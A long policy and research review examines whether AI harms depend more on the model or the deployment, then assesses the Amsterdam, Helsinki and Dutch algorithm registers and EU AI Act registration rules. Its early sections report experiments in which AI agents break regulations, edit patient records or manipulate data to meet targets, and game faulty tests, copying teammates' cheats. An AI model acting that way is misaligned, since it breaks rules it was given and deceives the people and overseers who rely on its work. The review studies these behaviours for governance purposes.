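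Voroshilov acknowledges most of the other weaknesses, and calls the result an existence proof rather than an estimate of how often agents break the law. The experiment covers one invented firm, one task and one jurisdiction. Voroshilov wrote the manager's messages and scored the breaches alone. Voroshilov also had to discard 51 early runs because the simulation had silently returned wrong search results during piloting. The idea of using a stated purpose as a control came from the experiment's own result. Voroshilov has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance, which is another reason for someone else to replicate the work. The code and logs are public, so that should be easy.

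### The same job with different models

Other researchers have kept the deployment fixed and changed the model. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, and the two suppliers with the right certificate charged nearly twice as much as the three without it. Across three wordings of the rule and four levels of enforcement, the most compliant model chose a certified supplier 89.5% of the time and the least compliant 43.5%. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' accounts of how they trained the models predicted how often a model complied.

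For a firm, the choice between those two models would matter about as much as writing the instructions properly. But the gap between models depended heavily on the situation. When the rule was a plain command with no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt noted only that the regulation existed and that a small fine was unlikely, and an employee cited an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. The choice of model hardly mattered in either case, and mattered most in situations between the two.

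The models also reacted differently to the same change. Mentioning a small, unlikely fine alongside the command left GPT-OSS-120B's compliance at 100% but cut Gemini 3 Flash's from 100% to 34%, apparently because Gemini treated the fine as a price. A strict instruction to obey the law whatever users asked raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance under pressure by 76 percentage points and GLM 4.7 Flash's by only 7. A safeguard that works well in one deployment may therefore do almost nothing in another with a different model.

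Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave twelve models 40 tasks with targets that were hard to meet honestly. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial when only 30 qualified, and it could edit the patients' records. Rates of deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The task mattered about as much. Two tasks asked for nearly the same statistical check on experimental data, one for a journal submission and the other for a grant renewal. The same models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs for the journal and 4.5% for the grant. Li and colleagues singled out this pair for its striking contrast, so the gap is not typical of differences between deployments.

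How much the deployment matters depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 never failed in 80 runs, so the deployment made no difference to its score. Upgrading to a newer model did not reliably reduce violations. The violation rate rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5, so a company that upgraded could have made its deployment riskier without changing anything else.

### When other agents are part of the deployment

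The setting can also change while the system is running. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass all the visible tests. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

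When agents running on the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating stayed the same throughout. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one in the record, usually marked as rejected, also cheated.

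One sentence in the team instructions also changed the failure rate several-fold, as in Voroshilov's experiment. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A description of the deployment written on the day it started could include that sentence, but it would not include the first cheat in a team, which no one in the organisation wrote or chose.

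Vaid repeated the main comparison with other models. The pattern held for every OpenAI model tested and for two small open ones, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This difference between companies is probably not permanent, since Vaid cites Hu and colleagues, who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted, so the results do not show how common such copying is among agent teams working in companies.

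### Crossing models with deployments

A crossed design runs every model in every deployment. Researchers can then divide the variation in results into parts due to the model, the deployment, and the pairing of the two, known as the interaction. The interaction captures cases like Gemini's, in which the same change affects one model but not another.

Okamoto and colleagues ran such a grid without calculating the shares, but their published figures allow a small example using the twelve models and two wordings of the rule, neither of which includes a fine. Compliance averages 98% when the rule is a command and 70% when the prompt only mentions that the regulation exists. Averaged over both wordings, individual models range from 51% to 100%. In the standard calculation, which adds up squared distances from the overall average of 84%, the model accounts for 38% of the variation, the wording for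 37% and the interaction for 25%. Part of the interaction is due to chance, because each figure rests on at most 25 runs.

Leaving out the three least compliant models, as a firm might if it had already ruled them out, lowers the model's share to 29% and raises the wording's to 44%, even though the remaining models behave as before. The shares depend on which models and deployments are in the grid, so nobody can say which matters more until someone specifies which models and deployments are realistic choices.

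*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions under six conditions, which differed in the reference material the model received. The condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, meaning wrong answers that could plausibly harm a patient. The model's family, such as Llama or Qwen, accounted for 8%.

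The 45% is the strongest number in favour of the deployment, but it needs two qualifications. First, models in one family can differ enormously in size and quality, and those differences fall into the 43% that neither factor nor their interaction explains. Second, two of the six conditions supplied an explanation written by a clinician who knew the right answer, which no hospital could provide for a real question. Average high-risk errors fell from 12.0% with no reference material to 2.6% with the clean version of that explanation. In the four conditions without it, the averages were between 9.6% and 12.0%, so much of the 45% must come from explanations that would not be available in practice.

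*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) ran each of six models in four set-ups (the bare model and three kinds of scaffolding) on four safety tests, and scored 60,112 answers. The choice of test explained 15.1% of the variation, the model 1.5% and the set-up 0.5%. Most of the rest was variation between individual answers. Wind and colleagues compared averages, which leaves out that variation, so the two studies' percentages are not on the same scale. Scaffolding also had large effects in opposite directions that cancel out in the average. One scaffold splits a question among several copies of the model and merges their answers. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, it made Claude Opus 4.6 less safe by 16.8 percentage points and Llama 4 safer by 18.8.

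*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) studies coding ability rather than harm, but it explains why it matters to test models and scaffolds in different combinations. Across all 166 test runs in the paper, the model appeared to account for 53% of the differences in ability and the scaffold for 38%. However, 93 of the models had run in only one scaffold, and 39 scaffolds had been used with only one model. For most runs, the effect of the model could not be separated from that of the scaffold, and the split depended mostly on the assumptions of the statistical method. Among runs where every model had been tested in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models, the shares were 81% for the model and 14% for the scaffold.

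| Study | What varied besides the model | Outcome | Model | Deployment | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okamoto and colleagues, twelve models | Two wordings of a rule | Compliance | 38% | 37% | 25% |
| Wind and colleagues | Six kinds of reference material | High-risk errors | 8% (family only) | 45% | 4% |
| Gringras | Four set-ups | Safe answers | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| *Model or Scaffold?*, crossed runs only | Scaffolds | Coding ability | 81% | 14% | 5% |

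The deployment column covers something different in each row, and no row varies the organisation, the purpose or the people affected, which are what a register entry would mainly describe. A better test would not be difficult. It could combine six models with Voroshilov's two sets of instructions and two of the databases, and 15 runs of each combination would make 360 runs. It would still measure only the failure rate, not severity or the number of uses.

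### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Field evidence is messier because organisations rarely change one thing at a time. Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and sent those above a threshold to an investigator. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. For *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports, June 2025), the city ran the journalists' tests on its own data and gave them the totals.

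The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens on applications from 2021 and 2022. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality. After the city reweighted the past cases in the training data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly vanished. The city then used the new version on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. This time, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, the share that found a problem hardly changed, and the city shelved the system that November.

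The bias reversed between the original model on old applications and the reweighted model on new ones, so both the model and the setting had changed. The fairer comparison follows the reweighted model alone, which went from near-equality between nationalities on the earlier data to a bias against Dutch applicants in the pilot. Even in that comparison, the applicants were new, and a flag now led to a real investigation, whereas the earlier checks had no consequences for anyone. The model had also been trained on past investigations in which more than half the cases deserved a closer look, while the city's caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. That mismatch could explain why the threshold sent too many people to investigators, but Lighthouse Reports found the new bias harder to explain.

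The Dutch government's Algorithm Register had an entry for the pilot. The entry listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach and cited the city's own bias analysis. Even if accurate, that analysis could not describe what happened over the summer, because it dated from before the pilot.

### The sepsis predictor, five years on

The Epic sepsis tool's poor reputation goes back to an outside validation in 2021. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the crossed design needed to separate the model's faults from the hospital's. It covers 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems that had moved to Epic's second version. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one kept silently scoring the same patients.

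Wong and colleagues measured how well each version separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 depending on the health system, and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version was better at all four health systems, so some of the poor performance came from the old model itself. They suggest one reason is that the old version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although doctors tend to order antibiotics once they suspect an infection. But the health system mattered about as much as the version, and the old version at its best site slightly outperformed the new one at its worst.

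Part of the new version's advantage comes from its deployment, because each health system had tuned it on its own past patients before switching it on. Even after this tuning, the alert threshold had to be set locally. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, and between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at those thresholds did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the tool locally. As of August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

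## What do the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers record, and how complete are they?

Epic could say how many organisations use its sepsis tool because it supplies all of them. No single supplier could list all the AI a city uses, because the city buys software from many companies and writes some of its own. If residents want to know where their city uses AI, the city has to make the list.

### The promise of 2020

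Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public AI registers on 28 September 2020. Floridi, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, called them the first cities in the world to do so. Helsinki started with five entries and Amsterdam with three.

The registers' founders, Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio (2020), wrote in their white paper *Public AI Registers* that every citizen should have "understandable and up-to-date information about how algorithms affect their lives". Haataja ran Saidot, the Finnish company whose software both registers used, and the other two worked for the cities. They reported that Amsterdam and Helsinki had more than thirty AI projects under way, so the first eight entries covered at most about a quarter of them. Some of those projects may not have reached the pilot stage, the minimum for an entry. An Amsterdam official told VentureBeat, in *Amsterdam and Helsinki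 launch algorithm registries to bring transparency to public deployments*, that the city would extend its register to all its algorithms.

The white paper recommends that each entry cover the system's goal and users, the people it affects, the responsible officials and suppliers, the data, the model's architecture, bias, human oversight and risks. The wording of its questions explains some of the gaps that appeared later. Haataja and colleagues ask how a city measures a system's performance but not for the results, and who is affected but not how many people. They recommend recording the version of each dataset but not of the model.

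They called a register "not a solution in itself" to biased developers or harmful algorithms, only a foundation for dealing with them. Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, was more hopeful. He argued that it "does not matter whether anyone actually will check the registers", because officials who know that somebody might be watching will behave better. But he doubted that openness alone would earn trust, and wanted residents to have a say while a city was still planning a system.

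### An entry from Helsinki

International House Helsinki helps people who have moved to the area from abroad, and its chatbot, Into, answers their questions. The City of Helsinki's *International House Helsinki Chatbot Into* follows the white paper's headings closely.

| Field | What the city wrote |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers newcomers' questions about official services at any hour |
| Contact | The department, the supplier (IBM), an email address and a phone number |
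| Data | Sample questions supplied by service staff, and logs of conversations, which the city deletes 30 days after analysing them |
| Data processing | IBM's Watson Assistant, run from a data centre in Frankfurt; a customer can ask for a human instead |
| Performance | The city records usage, customer feedback and the share of questions answered correctly |
| Non-discrimination | English only; cannot correct spelling mistakes, which may hinder people who are not native speakers |
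| Human oversight | Staff review the logs and the questions Into could not answer, and write new answers |
| Risks | Users may type in personal data; software deletes social security numbers and email addresses, and staff look for the rest |

The city acknowledges the language problem, which is a particular drawback for a service aimed at newcomers. It measures how often Into is right but does not publish the figure. The entry also leaves out the version of IBM's product, how many people have used Into, and when the entry was last changed. The only risks it discusses concern personal data. It does not mention wrong answers, which seem the more obvious danger, for instance if one sends somebody to the wrong office just before a deadline.

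The City of Helsinki's *Helsinki chatbot* describes Urho, a chatbot about sport and outdoor activities, and its paragraphs on data, performance, oversight and risks match Into's nearly word for word. Both chatbots run on the same IBM product, so some repetition is natural. But a person settling in a new country has much more to lose from a bad answer than a person looking for a ski trail. The shared text hides that difference because it describes the AI system and includes little about either deployment.

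### An entry from Amsterdam

Amsterdam now publishes its entries in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. One entry describes a research trial of a generative AI chatbot, and the city will use the results to decide whether to adopt the technology. Under "considerations", the city explains that its employees were already using such tools and lists what it wants to find out, including how people talk to a bot, what sensitive information they enter, what they do with the results, and how much the technology is worth to the city. Under "human intervention", it states that the chatbot makes no independent decisions.

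This entry explains the city's motives better than Helsinki's does. But it still leaves open what data people type in and how they use the answers, and a reader would want to look up both. Readers will find out only if an official updates the entry after the trial.

The form behind the entry has more fields than Helsinki's. Janssen (2023), in *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, names several, including impact, proportionality, data sources, methods and models, monitoring, and the procedure for appealing against a decision. The appeal procedure probably matters most to someone who has just lost a benefit, and Helsinki's pages have no heading for it. None of the fields Janssen names is for the number of people affected, and the model's version would have to go into the free text on methods.

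Each Amsterdam entry is also labelled with the date of the last change, a category, the system's status ("in use", "in development" or "out of use") and the impact assessments the city has made.

### How many entries, and how old?

The City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* listed nine systems in September 2026, four more than at launch. Eight are chatbots, one of them retired, and the ninth manages how books move between library branches. Yet the city's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* promises a constantly updated view of all the AI systems the city uses.

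The text of the entries gives reason to doubt both promises. Urho's description begins with a notice that the service has closed, then says it "is in use on the Sports and Recreation websites". The register describes the library system, which the city introduced in May 2019, as "still in the deployment phase". No entry mentions generative AI, at least three and a half years after it became a common office tool. Helsinki may use very little of it, but the City of Helsinki's *Get to know AI Register* refers to several AI pilots across the city's sectors, and the list identifies no system as a pilot.

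A Helsinki resident would also have to look elsewhere for systems that other public bodies run. For example, Kela, Finland's national benefits agency, opened its own register in February 2026 with information on all the AI applications it uses (Kela, 2026).

Amsterdam has done much more. The Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* showed 61 entries in April 2026, and by June the city had 69. Of the 61, 45 were in use, five were in development and 11 were out of use, including Smart Check, the abandoned welfare model. Keeping retired systems listed is useful because people they affected may have questions years later.

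Officials last changed 58 of the 61 entries between 9 and 17 September 2025, and the other three earlier that year. The city seems to have reviewed its whole list in one campaign, and then did not change any of these entries for nearly seven months. With 45 systems in use, it is unlikely that none of them changed in that time.

The impact assessment field is the easiest to check for completeness, and it was blank in 33 of the 61 entries. Many of those entries describe harmless systems, such as lamppost records and groundwater models. But the field was also blank for 11 of the 32 systems that Amsterdam calls "impactful", including a face comparison tool used to detect people registering with somebody else's identity document. A reader can't tell from a blank field whether the city skipped the assessment or did it without recording it. Only three entries listed an IAMA, the Dutch assessment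 of an algorithm's effects on human rights.

### From two cities to a national register

The Dutch government launched a national register, the Algorithm Register, in 2022, partly in response to a motion in parliament. It covers all kinds of public bodies and includes algorithms that are not AI, such as fixed rules for awarding a benefit. Janssen found about 160 descriptions in it in 2023. It had 1,432 in May 2026, and the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 1,450 on 5 June, from 513 affiliated organisations.

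That is 416 more descriptions than in July 2025, a rise of 40%. Organisations added 81 descriptions in December 2025 but only 20 in May 2026.

| Category | Descriptions, June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI system | 41 | 3% |
| Impactful algorithm | 653 | 45% |
| Other algorithm | 757 | 52% |

More than half of the register therefore consists of algorithms that their owners consider neither high-risk nor impactful. Listing minor tools does no harm, but it makes the total number of entries a poor guide to how much the public can learn about the systems that matter most.

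Affiliation is also a weak measure, because an organisation can join without publishing anything. By June 2026, about 195 of the 342 municipalities had published. About 89 others, including Maastricht, Zwolle and Dordrecht, had joined without publishing, and nearly 60 had not joined. Only two of the 25 regional public health services had entries, although some of their systems may appear under a city's name, as Amsterdam's health service avatars do.

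The number of entries depends heavily on how keen local officials are to register algorithms. Asten, a small municipality in the south, has 13 descriptions, while the large technology city of Eindhoven nearby has six. Asten is unlikely to use twice as many algorithms as Eindhoven.

### Has the quality improved?

Janssen found that 54% of the register's fields were empty in 2023, as were 61% of Amsterdam's. Organisations had left the provider field blank in 98% of entries, so readers could rarely find out who had supplied a system. Only a third of the longer texts were easy enough for an ordinary reader by a standard readability formula. At least one entry contradicted itself about whether the algorithm used the national population register.

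Janssen also reports that organisations had correctly filled in only about 15% of "typed" fields, meaning dates, web addresses, email addresses and the type of algorithm. The low figure seems mostly to reflect fields left blank rather than filled in wrongly. Janssen's percentages fit a set of 117 entries, which would mean that 13 entries had something in the web address field and 10 of those had a valid address. That is 77% of the filled-in fields but under 9% of all entries. It is more worrying that only 22% of entries had a valid email address, because the rest gave readers no working email contact.

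The Ministry of the Interior's register team has since fixed several of the causes. According to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024), editors who leave a required field empty have received an error message since December 2023. The final version of the form, Publication Standard 1.0, became compulsory for new descriptions in February 2024, and all 61 Amsterdam entries now use it. In 2023 organisations filled in the status field in their own words, such as "active", "working" and "in use", but Amsterdam's entries now have one of three fixed labels.

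Organisations can also start from templates that suppliers have written for popular products, which save small municipalities a lot of work and should reduce the number of blank fields. But a supplier can only describe its product, so municipalities still have to add how they use it. If they don't, the Helsinki problem will recur on a national scale, with many complete entries that contain little information about the deployment.

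Rights assessments remain rare despite better forms. In Janssen's data, two of 117 entries described one. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found in *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025) that organisations had carried one out for 5% of 1,000 registered algorithms. Repeating all of Janssen's measurements would show how far the other fields have improved, and it would not take long because anyone can download the register.

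### How much is missing?

The best estimate of coverage comes from auditors who asked organisations which AI systems they used. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), 70 central government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% of these, or about 22, were in the Algorithm Register.

That percentage overstates the failure somewhat. Registration was voluntary, and the 433 include 167 experiments and 141 discontinued systems. The court's full report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, counts 120 systems in use. It also finds that 140 of the 433 deal directly with citizens or businesses, for example by choosing whom to inspect. Even if all 22 registered systems were in that group, the register would have covered only 16% of it. The register began to grow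 quickly after this count, so coverage is probably higher now, but nobody has repeated the count. The auditors also asked only central government, not municipalities.

The audit also helps explain why registers contain so few results. For 42 of the 120 systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system was performing as they had hoped, sometimes because they had never set a goal. They had assessed the risks of fewer than half of the systems in use or under trial. Helsinki leaves Into's known error rate out of its register, but in many cases there may be no error rate to publish.

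Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, also pointed out that government organisations assess the risk of their own systems, which gives them an incentive to choose "minimal risk" and avoid the stricter rules. The same incentive could distort the register's categories, since a system labelled "other" attracts less attention than one labelled "impactful".

### The call for a legal duty

In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority urged the government to require public bodies to register their algorithms. It praised Amsterdam and the customs service, but more than half of municipalities and over three quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. The authority argued that with 1,000 algorithms registered, the pioneering phase was over.

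Members of parliament raised the question in January, and the state secretary answered in September in a letter to the lower house, the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Officials had already advised against a law because they expected it to slow registration, take a lot of time and money, and require costly supervision. Instead, they recommended binding self-regulation and other measures to encourage filing.

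The officials had a point about supervision, because a duty that nobody enforces may add little. But any arrangement that found missing entries would have the same cost, so the argument is more against checking than against a law. The voluntary approach has had some success, with the share of municipalities with at least one description rising from under half in July 2025 to about 57% in June 2026. The remaining 43% may be harder to persuade, since they have already had three years of encouragement.

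A legal duty would also need exceptions. The Dutch government noted in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (the lower house) that fraudsters could adapt their behaviour if they knew what a risk-selection algorithm looks for. Organisations may therefore leave out the sensitive indicators or, in some cases, the whole algorithm, if they can justify it. The reason is sound, but it applies most often to fraud detection and inspection, where mistakes can seriously harm people. A public body could disclose that such a system exists, what it is for and how to appeal without revealing its indicators.

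### Harmless systems on display

*Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021), a reply to Floridi's article by two researchers who had done fieldwork on Dutch digital government, was the earliest detailed criticism of the registers. Amsterdam's register then had three entries: a system that checked parked cars, one that sent complaints about public spaces to the right department, and one that estimated who might be illegally letting a home to tourists. Helsinki's entries were mostly chatbots. Neither register covered welfare or policing, although a Dutch court had recently stopped a welfare fraud detection system and the government had fallen in 2021 over a child benefit scandal in which automated systems led to false accusations against thousands of families.

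Cath and Jansen expected this to continue, because a city has political reasons not to disclose its most sensitive systems voluntarily. They also found that Amsterdam had removed two entries from its homepage during 2021 without explanation, including one for a system that monitored whether people kept their distance in crowds during the pandemic.

They also argued that a register listing only the city's own systems could lead residents to believe there was less surveillance than there was. The parking entry left out the scanning vehicles that companies drove through the same streets, and the crowd-monitoring entry left out police trials of facial recognition in the same places. They called this "ethics theater", by analogy with airport checks that make passengers feel safe without making them safer.

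Their deepest objection would apply even to a perfect register. A city registers a system after deciding to use it, so the register does not address whether the city should use AI for that purpose at all. It may even make that question harder to raise, by presenting AI as an ordinary utility like water or gas. Transparency helps only if somebody has the power to act on the information, and in practice that task falls to a few overstretched campaigners and journalists.

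The cities gave only partial answers. City staff in Amsterdam told Cath and Jansen that they knew about the register's limits, some of which the white paper had acknowledged. Niemi, a Helsinki official, told Cities Today that the city did not think it had yet met a case that was both complicated and relatively high-risk. If so, a list of chatbots may accurately reflect Helsinki's use of AI, but that would not justify leaving out the pilots.

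Amsterdam has since added systems to its register, including a form that can award a benefit automatically, a tool that deducts other income from social assistance, a model for detecting illegal subletting, and Smart Check. Cath and Jansen predicted that cities would keep welfare off their registers, which was wrong for Amsterdam. They were right that a municipal register leaves out systems that companies and the police use in the same streets, and adding more municipal systems doesn't change that. Their objection about timing also still stands. Amsterdam lists five systems in development, which gives residents a chance to object early, but only after the city has decided to build them.

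### Who reads the registers?

Neither city's pages show how many people visit or what feedback they send, although resident feedback was one of the white paper's aims and Helsinki ends each entry by asking whether it was useful. The best evidence on readers comes from *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025), which draws on interviews with 27 people in the Netherlands and an analysis of 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for public bodies that fill in registers, and others worked for oversight authorities and campaign groups, which ought to be among the most interested readers.

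The oversight authorities and campaign groups did not find the registers useful, and public organisations disclosed selectively, as Cath and Jansen had said. But Nieuwenhuizen also found signs of a disciplining effect within the organisations, which could lead them to use algorithms more responsibly. She concluded that registers were not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but "a meaningful box-ticking exercise for public organizations".

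A staff member at the Dutch competition authority, the ACM, for example, told NL Digital Government that the national register had prompted the authority to update and expand its internal list of algorithms and to ask whether they were up to standard. The story is bound to be favourable, since it comes from a government website promoting a government project. Still, it fits what Nieuwenhuizen heard and gives Floridi some support. A register may improve an organisation's behaviour before any member of the public reads it, because somebody has to find out what the organisation is running to fill it in. That benefit could fade once officials have the list and only need to copy it.

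The registers lack readers partly because nobody has decided who those readers are. *The map is not the territory* (2025), a study of Rotterdam's register, cites the city's auditors, who could not tell whom the register was meant to inform. It was too technical for residents and not technical enough for experts. The study proposes treating a register as a map that directs each kind of reader to fuller documents elsewhere in the organisation. Its example is Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. A claimant might want to know how to challenge the advice, while an auditor would want to see how lawyers checked the rules, and a single paragraph could not serve both.

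The founders also hoped the registers would build trust. The Rotterdam study cites a 2023 experiment by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen on how people judge automated decisions, and concludes from it that transparency can build trust in government if people can access and understand the information. But the experiment tested openness about the algorithm behind a decision, not a register, and someone who has just received a decision has far more reason to read an explanation than someone browsing a city's website. Nobody seems to have directly compared the trust of residents who have read real register entries with that of residents who have not. Such a comparison should include an entry with bad news, such as a high error rate, because a register that raised trust only by leaving out bad news would be doing what Cath and Jansen feared.

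## Which laws require deployments to be registered, and are they obeyed?

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers voluntarily, and Dutch public bodies can still choose whether to file. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies and public bodies to enter certain AI systems in a central database run by the European Commission. China, Britain, the US federal government, California and New York City already have filing or disclosure requirements in force, and their experience gives some idea of what the EU can expect.

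### Who files in the EU database

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses for which a system must be registered in the database. They fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. *AI Act*, the European Commission's online guide to the law, gives examples including exam scoring, software that sorts CVs, and credit scoring that could deny somebody a loan. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk, but Article 49, which requires registration, covers only Annex III.

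*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the duties as they have stood since July 2026.

| Who files | What they register | Fields | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Itself and the system | 13, including purpose, data, operating logic and instructions for use | One per system |
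| Provider that judges its Annex III system not to be high-risk | Itself and the system | 7 | One per system |
| Public body that uses a high-risk system | Itself and its use of the system | 5 | One per use |
| Private organisation that uses a high-risk system | Nothing | None | None |

Suppose a company sells CV-sorting software to 300 private employers and 20 public ones. The database will have one entry from the company and 20 from the public employers. It will show 20 of the 320 deployments, about 6%, even though everyone has obeyed the law. The company must list the EU countries where it has sold the software, but not its customers or how many it has.

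The European Commission's *Article 71*, the official text on the database, provides for deployer entries only from public bodies and those acting for them. The Act's preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows other deployers to register voluntarily, but a private deployer such as a bank might have trouble doing so.

### What a deployer's entry would contain

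A public body's entry has five fields: its name and contact details, the name and contact details of the person filing, a link to the provider's entry, a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment, and a summary of its data protection assessment if it made one. There is no field for the number of people affected, the date the system came into use, the model's version, or what the system may do without human involvement. The system's purpose appears only in the provider's entry, which describes the use the provider intended.

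The rights assessment is therefore the only source of information specific to the deployment. Before first use, the deployer must describe the process the system is part of, how long and how often the system will run, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, how humans will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The full assessment would make a better deployment entry than anything in the Helsinki register. But the public gets only a summary of its "findings", and one sentence reporting that the city found no significant risks would be enough to complete that field.

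The complete assessment results go to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. Private organisations must also send theirs if they provide public services, or if they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. These organisations do not have to register, so the authority will build up a partial list of private deployments that nobody else can see. Publishing the names and purposes from those notifications would extend the database with little extra work.

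In the earlier example, the city's system for ranking benefit applications affects access to public assistance, so its provider would register the system and the city would register its use. The school's homework tutor cannot change marks and would probably not need to be registered, although a tutor that graded pupils or decided what they studied next could fall under the education category. The firm's purchasing agent would not need to be registered, however much money it can spend, because buying supplies is not an Annex III use.

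Private deployers can also have to register, because Article 25 makes an organisation the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary AI system a new, high-risk purpose. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants may therefore have to register as a provider. The law firm Paul, Weiss warns in its July 2026 commentary that configuring a general-purpose model for an Annex III use can be enough to make an organisation a provider. Many employers that do this will not know they have become providers, so this is one of the areas where entries are most likely to be missing.

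Under the Act, a public body that finds a high-risk system missing from the database must not use it and must tell the provider or distributor. Hadfield and her co-authors wanted customers to check that models were registered too. The Act puts no such duty on private customers, so a provider that sells only to companies faces less pressure to register. It could still be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for failing to register a high-risk system. Each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined.

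### The part the public cannot see

Registrations in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section of the database that only the Commission and designated national supervisors can access. Providers' entries there omit the description of the data and operating logic, the instructions for use and any certificate. A police force that uses a system files only its own name, the name of the person filing and a link to the provider's entry. Its filing does not include its rights assessment, so supervisors would have to look for that elsewhere.

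Some secrecy is reasonable here, as it is for fraud detection. But the restriction covers whole areas of government, whether or not an entry contains anything sensitive. Article 49 does not require the Commission to publish even the total number of entries. By comparison, Dutch organisations must justify leaving an algorithm out of the national register.

Two other groups of systems are hard to find. AI for critical infrastructure, such as the control of a power grid, goes into national registers, and Article 49 does not specify what information they must contain or who may read them. Companies testing high-risk systems in real conditions before launch must register the tests, but only regulators see those entries unless the company agrees to publish them. The entries must name the deployers taking part, whereas the Act never requires a provider to name deployers after launch.

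### The exemption that must be registered

A system can perform an Annex III task and still be exempt from the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk and only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. A tool that only sorts job applications into folders by date might qualify. Systems that profile people never qualify. Paul, Weiss reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines an agent has to qualify as a whole, so a company could not split it into harmless-looking steps and exempt each one.

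The provider makes this judgement itself. The original Act required it to write down its reasons and register the system, so that regulators would at least know which systems to check. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. Industry largely welcomed the proposal, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, while civil society groups and some legislators warned that it would create a loophole in enforcement. The EU's data protection bodies also objected.

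The proposal failed. Parliament adopted the amended package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that providers must still register these systems and show regulators their written assessment on request.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), as adopted, shortens the registration by deleting two of its nine fields: the provider's short summary of why it considers the system not to be high-risk, and the list of member states where the system is available. The preamble calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and justifies the cuts as more proportionate.

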